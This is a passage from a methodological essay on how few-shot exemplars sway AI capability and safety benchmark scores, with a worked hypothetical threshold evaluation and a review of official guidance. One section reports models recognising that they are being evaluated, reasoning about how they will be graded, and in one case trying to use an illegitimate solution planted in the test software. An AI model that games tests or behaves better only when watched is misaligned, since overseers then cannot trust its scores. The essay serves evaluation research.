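θₘ is the model's baseline tendency to refuse, κₘ is its sensitivity to refusals in the exemplars, and βᵢ is how hard item i is to refuse. The remaining term, eₘₛ, is the model's reaction to everything else about that particular set. If the second reading is right, θ and κ explain most of the differences between sets. If the first is right, e dominates.

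In a hypothetical example, Model D has a baseline of −1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, while both values are 0 for Model E. With e and β at 0, they refuse at these rates.

| Refusals among five exemplars | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 62% | 50% |
| 5 | 82% | 50% |

The models swap places as the number of refusals rises, but two stable numbers per model predict every result. The reversals in *SafetyRepro* are therefore compatible with stable traits. They are also compatible with a large e, and one exemplar set per level is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

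To tell the readings apart, an evaluator needs several exemplar sets for each number of refusals, and reruns of each set to measure the noise. The evaluator would estimate θ and κ from some of the sets, then use those estimates to predict refusal rates under the other sets, on new items. If the predictions are about as accurate as the noise allows, the model responds to context in a regular way. If reruns of the same set agree but sets with equally many refusals give very different rates, either the exemplars have an important feature that the evaluator hasn't counted, or no general rule exists. The evaluator could then use records of the same models in ordinary use to check whether θ predicts anything outside the test.

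No study has done this with exemplars, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Didenko and colleagues found stable rankings across topics, roles and languages, which supports the second reading. They also found that models differed up to 6.5-fold in how much the assigned role changed their answers. This supports the second reading too, because κ would vary between models in the same way, but the study didn't test whether a model's sensitivity to some roles predicts its sensitivity to others. STONIC, another study they describe, provides evidence against that reading. The values a model expressed in a questionnaire had a median rank correlation of only 0.04 with those in its written responses to situations.

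Emergent misalignment turned out to be fairly predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the model layer that gave the best result. They found no such pattern when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. Exemplars also act through the prompt, so the pattern found for fine-tuning may not hold for them.

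### Exemplars that reveal a test

Exemplars may also affect behaviour by signalling to the model that it is being tested. A series of questions, each followed by "Answer:" and a letter, looks more like a benchmark than a user's message. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, part of the exemplars' effect could come from this cue.

Recent models often recognise tests. Nolan reported in *'I think you're testing me'* (October 2025) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being evaluated. Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

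In one test, OpenAI gave models very difficult security problems and placed a second, illegitimate solution in the software that ran the test. GPT-6 Astra never tried to use it, while another OpenAI model, Sol, tried most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, points out that in 50% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. This doesn't prove that the model would have cheated otherwise, but it means that the good score leaves open whether the model would behave as well outside a test. Counting such remarks probably underestimates awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

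Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in the system prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The models' estimated tendency to refuse harmful requests rose by a median of 1.69 in log-odds, enough to turn a refusal rate of 50% into 84%. The prompt combined a cue that the models were being evaluated with an instruction to be cautious, so the cue alone would probably have a smaller effect.

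The shift was also hard to detect from the answers alone. A statistic that checks whether a model's pattern of answers fits its estimated trait caught only 35% of these runs, because the model had become more cautious on all items at once. Comparing the estimate with an earlier one for the same model caught 84%. An evaluator who suspects that exemplars reveal that a model is being tested could compare each model's estimated trait under benchmark-style exemplars with its estimate under exemplars made from ordinary conversations with the same content. If all the exemplar sets look like a benchmark, scores can agree perfectly across sets and still fail to reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use.

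## Designing and reporting an evaluation that can be defended

An evaluator can change a few-shot score in many ways without noticing, so the best protection is to settle the claim, the exemplars and the decision rule before seeing any results. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the EU, calls this preregistration and recommends it. Under preregistration, evaluators write and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model.

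In a hypothetical example, a developer has a new model, K, and a four-option multiple-choice test on troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Human experts average 60% on the test. Under the developer's safety framework, a score of 60% or more triggers stronger safeguards.

### Claim, trait and exemplar population

The evaluator starts by writing down a threshold claim, that K answers fewer than 60% of such questions correctly on average over the exemplar sets a careful user might choose. This claim uses the average because the users of concern can't check the answers. There is also a ranking claim, that K does better than its predecessor J.

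The trait being measured is the ability to find faults in written protocols, including faults in calculations such as dilutions. Writing this definition down early makes it harder to remove inconvenient questions later.

The exemplars come from 60 solved questions that never appear in the test. A program draws five at random, puts them in random order, and rejects any set in which one answer letter occurs more than twice. The instruction lists the four letters and says that exactly one is right. Everything else in the prompt stays fixed.

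### Pilot and main run

The pilot runs 50 questions under ten exemplar sets, twice each, for a total of 1,000 calls. The evaluator doesn't reuse these questions. The table splits the variance of K's answers by source. Its last two columns apply the variance formula from generalizability theory to a score on 400 new questions.

| Source | Variance in the pilot | Share of error with one set | Share of error with ten sets |
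|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.14 | 23% | 75% |
| Exemplar sets | 0.0009 | 60% | 19% |
| Question × set | 0.03 | 5% | 2% |
| Run-to-run noise | 0.075 | 12% | 4% |

The standard error would be 3.9 points with one exemplar set and 2.2 with ten. Using more than ten sets would reduce it little further, because the choice of 400 questions alone contributes 1.9 points. The pilot's estimate of the spread between exemplar sets, about 3 points, is rough, but even if the true spread were 5 points, the standard error with ten sets would be only 2.5.

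In the main run, K and J each answer 400 questions under the same ten new sets. K also repeats two of the sets in full. Its scores on the repeats differ from the originals by 1 and 2 points, about what the noise in the pilot would produce.

### Checking the prompts and the scoring

Before looking at any totals, the evaluator should read some complete prompts as the model received them. An early version of the code for *SafetyRepro* cut prompts off after 2,048 tokens, which removed the test question from long few-shot prompts. After Li and colleagues fixed this and seven other bugs, one score changed by 51 points. The corrected code cuts from the front, so an overlong prompt keeps its question but loses its first exemplars. The evaluator should therefore also record how many exemplars reached the model.

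Two people then mark 20 of K's replies from each set by hand. In four of the 200 replies, K gave the right answer in words without its letter, and the extraction rule missed it. The evaluator corrects the rule and rescores all the saved replies from both models, which raises K's average from 55.7% to 57.4%. With the uncorrected score, the 95% interval would have ended at 59.9%, and the evaluator would have wrongly stopped and declared K below the line.

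### Looking for shifts

With only two models, the evaluator can't test single questions for differential item functioning (DIF), but can test groups of questions. Model K scores 61.0% on questions whose correct letter matches the last exemplar's and 56.2% on the rest, so it probably copies that letter sometimes when unsure. Copying barely affects its average score, because the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters and a copied letter is right about as often as a guess.

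K beats J with nine of the ten exemplar sets and by 6 points on average. The lead has a standard deviation of 4 points across sets, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 9 points for the average lead on these questions. The claim that K ranks above J therefore holds for this test.

### The decision rule

| 95% interval for K's score | Action |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 60% | Report that K is below the line |
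| Entirely at or above 60% | Apply the stronger safeguards |
| Spans 60% after the first 400 questions | Run 400 held-back questions under ten new sets and combine the results |
| Still spans 60% after all 800 | Apply the stronger safeguards |

K's first interval is 53.2% to 61.6%, so the evaluator runs the second batch, and K scores 54.8% on it. The combined score is 56.1%, with an interval from 53.1% to 59.1%, which puts K below the line.

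Each stage gives a model whose true score is 60% about a 2.5% chance of passing, so two stages keep the total risk to at most about 5%. An evaluator who kept adding questions until the interval fell below the line would pass such models much more often. A model just below the line, with a true score of 57%, has only about an even chance of passing. That seems acceptable for a danger threshold, but a developer could improve the model's chance by writing more questions.

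### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence needed | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Both models' scores on the same items and sets, and an interval for the gap | The lead changes from set to set |
| A is below a fixed line | Several sets from a stated population, checked scoring, and an interval that covers items and sets | The interval spans the line |
| Models improve by a certain amount per year | Old and new models tested with the same sets, and gains measured on the trait scale | The gain shrinks when the old model gets the new exemplars |
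| The exemplars make no important difference | An equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance | The interval extends beyond the margin |
| Users can't get A above a certain score | A serious search for good exemplars, with the best set scored on separate items | The score keeps rising as the search continues |
| A tends to refuse harmless requests | Several sets for each number of refusals in the exemplars, and records of ordinary use | Refusals in the test don't predict refusals in ordinary use |

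Lin also describes the evidence that different claims need in psychology research. Someone who uses a model only to label texts needs to show that its labels agree with a trusted standard, such as human coding, on new data. A claim that a model has a stable pattern of behaviour needs much more, including consistent results across reruns and equivalent prompts, and scores that relate to other measures as theory predicts. Lin calls it a category error to support a claim about a model with evidence that only justifies using it as a tool. A developer makes this mistake by validating one fixed prompt for a product and then presenting the score as a property of the model.

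### When invariance fails

Suppose 40 of the first 400 questions involve calculations. K gets 86% of them right with the three exemplar sets that include a calculation, but 20% with the other seven. On the remaining 360 questions, K scores 59.3% either way.

Dropping the 40 questions would make the test more stable, but it would raise K's score from 57.4% to 59.3% and remove calculations from a test that is supposed to cover them. Dropping questions is easier to defend when they are faulty, for example ambiguous. The evaluator could instead keep the 40 questions, mark them as unstable and estimate a separate difficulty for each one under each kind of exemplar set. Those estimates require results from many models, and K's percentage would still depend on the exemplars.

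Reporting by condition gives 62.0% for exemplar sets with a calculation and 55.4% for sets without one. This is the most informative option, but the first score is above the threshold and the second is below it, so the plan must state in advance which score determines the result.

Averaging produces a single score that depends on how many of the exemplar sets include a worked calculation. If 60% of the sets included one instead of 30%, the average would be 59.4%. The evaluator could also limit the claim to sets without a calculation. That would suit a product whose fixed prompt has none, but not a danger threshold, because anyone can add a calculation to a prompt. For a danger threshold, it is safest to report the scores for both conditions and use the higher score to decide whether the model crosses the threshold.

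### The GRID card

*SafetyRepro* proposes the GRID card as a standard way to disclose such dependence. The card has six fields, filled in here for the first batch of K's evaluation.

| Field | K's entry |
|---|---|
| Exact settings | Model version, prompt template, exemplar set 1, scoring rule |
| Score under those settings | 57% |
| Lowest, average and highest score in a named group of settings | 53%, 57% and 63% over ten exemplar sets |
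| Stability of the verdict | 36% of pairs of sets disagree about the 60% line |
| Stability of the ranking | K ahead of J under nine of ten sets |
| What did not vary | Instruction, number of exemplars, language |

If a share p of n settings puts a model at or above the line, the share of pairs that disagree is

2n/(n − 1) × p(1 − p)

Two of K's ten exemplar sets fall on one side of the threshold and eight on the other, so 36% of the pairs of sets give different results. In *SafetyRepro*, Mistral 7B scored at least 50% on TruthfulQA under exactly half of the 48 configurations, so with a 50% threshold, 51% of the pairs of configurations give different results. Qwen2.5 7B's scores on the same benchmark ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%.

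Li and colleagues warn that developers can game the card by choosing which settings to include. If K's developer listed only exemplar sets without a calculation, the verdict would look much more stable. In their own study, Li and colleagues fixed the list of settings before seeing the results and gave a source or reason for each, but afterwards they chose the thresholds and which results to highlight. They suggest that for official use, someone other than the developer should control the card. For a few-shot test, the card should also include the rule for drawing exemplars and the questions in each set, in order.

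Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 94% acknowledged uncertainty, but typically only in a disclaimer, and that few of the benchmarks repeated runs or varied the prompts. Their ten recommendations include quantifying uncertainty, stating which risks a benchmark leaves out, and recording the exact prompts, judge versions, scoring guides and random seeds.

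They also recommend weighting failures by how common each kind of request is. In their data, self-harm makes up about 0.05% of real queries and sexual content about 5.9%. If new exemplars lowered a model's refusal rate by 2 points in both categories, then per 100,000 queries it would answer one more self-harm request and about 119 more requests for sexual content. The weighting helps show which exemplar effects would matter in use, provided the evaluator also considers how serious each failure is.

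### Safety scores without an answer key

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose three checks for comparing the safety of models when no labelled test exists. They tried the checks on SimpleAudit, a tool in which one AI model (the auditor) questions the model under test and another (the judge) grades the conversation. The main trial used eight scenarios in Norwegian.

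| Check | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score responds to a known difference in safety | Compare safety-trained models with versions whose refusals have been disabled | A safe run outscored an unsafe one 89% to 100% of the time |
| The tested model matters more than the tools | Split the variance by tested model, auditor and judge | Partial η² of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.25 |
| Scores repeat | Compare the average of fewer runs with the average of all ten | Typical gap of 8.3 points with one run and 0.9 with nine |

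Partial η² is the variance due to one factor divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance, so the three values can add up to more than 1.

The 0.9 makes the scores look more repeatable than they are, because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. If single-run scores typically differ from that average by 8.3 points and are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 11 points and the ten-run average has a standard error of about 3.5. That is too large to establish a 5-point difference between two models. Scores varied less in a later comparison with 36 scenarios, where the two reported standard deviations are 4.4 and 5.0 points.

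In that comparison, the 27-billion-parameter version of Borealis scored 6.0 points higher than Gemma 3 of the same size and had fewer critical failures overall, but its critical failure rate in the language scenarios was 3.8 points higher. Gautam and colleagues therefore want reports to give scores, differences by category, critical failures and uncertainty together, to name the auditor and judge used, and to state what the result does not establish.

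An evaluator could apply the same checks to exemplar sets. Safe models should outscore the same models with refusals disabled under every admissible set, and the choice of model should explain more of the variance in scores than the choice of exemplars. Passing would show that the score responds to the model's behaviour, but not that it predicts safety in use. Disabling refusals creates only one kind of unsafe model, so the check provides little evidence about other properties, such as truthfulness.

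### What official texts ask for

According to the International Network, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Exemplars matter for all three. Nobody can reproduce a few-shot score without knowing the exemplars, and a score that holds with only one set of them may not carry over to real use.

The Network's own guide tells evaluators to record every change they make to a prompt and to tune prompts on different items from those that produce the final score. It also advises running each item several times, which measures noise but not the effect of the exemplars. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to vary the prompts between runs covers both. The Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning as a starting point, but says the absolute number of items matters more. If K's evaluator had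 kept only a quarter of the 850 questions for the final score, the interval would have been about ±5.3 points instead of ±3.0.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft of voluntary practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft discusses prompt sensitivity and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also recommend repeated runs and systematic rewording as part of the basic design. In their tests of 14 models, accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024, but reliability had improved only marginally.

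A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, presents mixed-effects models for analyzing benchmark results. NIST applied them to results from 22 AI models to separate sources of variance and estimate item difficulty. An analyst could add a term for exemplar sets to such a mixed-effects model.

Other US rules are unfinished or not public. The White House said in August 2026 that it had completed a voluntary testing framework, but it had released neither the document nor the metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task ("SI" is the US administration's term for AI).

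### Cost and secrecy

K's evaluation took 9,800 calls, about 12 times as many as asking each of the 800 questions once. An evaluator who needs only the average can draw a fresh exemplar set for each question. This would take 800 calls and no pilot, and the interval would be about ±3.4 points, compared with ±3.0 for the full design. The ordinary standard error would include the effect of the exemplars, because every answer would come from a new question and a new set. But the evaluator would not learn that two of the first ten sets put K's score above the threshold.

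Agent tasks can cost far more per run, and the International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with small budgets should prioritize. Changing the exemplars between planned repeats is a good candidate because it adds almost no cost. An evaluator who planned to run every task five times with the same sample transcript can use a different transcript each time. The evaluator still needs a few exact repeats to measure the noise.

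Full disclosure also has risks. If developers train on published questions, later scores will be too high, and in a dangerous-capability evaluation the questions may be hazardous. The evaluator can publish the rule for drawing exemplars and the results for each exemplar set, and give the questions only to an auditor. If the evaluator also publishes a cryptographic hash of the question and exemplar files before the run, the auditor can later confirm that nobody changed them.

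Publishing only the exemplars is safer than publishing the test, but a developer could still train a model to do well after those examples. Drawing new sets from a private pool for each evaluation avoids this. NIST is already testing models on hidden data in a programme that will initially cover models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden questions can still leak when the evaluator sends them to a developer's servers, so the evaluator also needs the developer to agree not to keep them or train on them.
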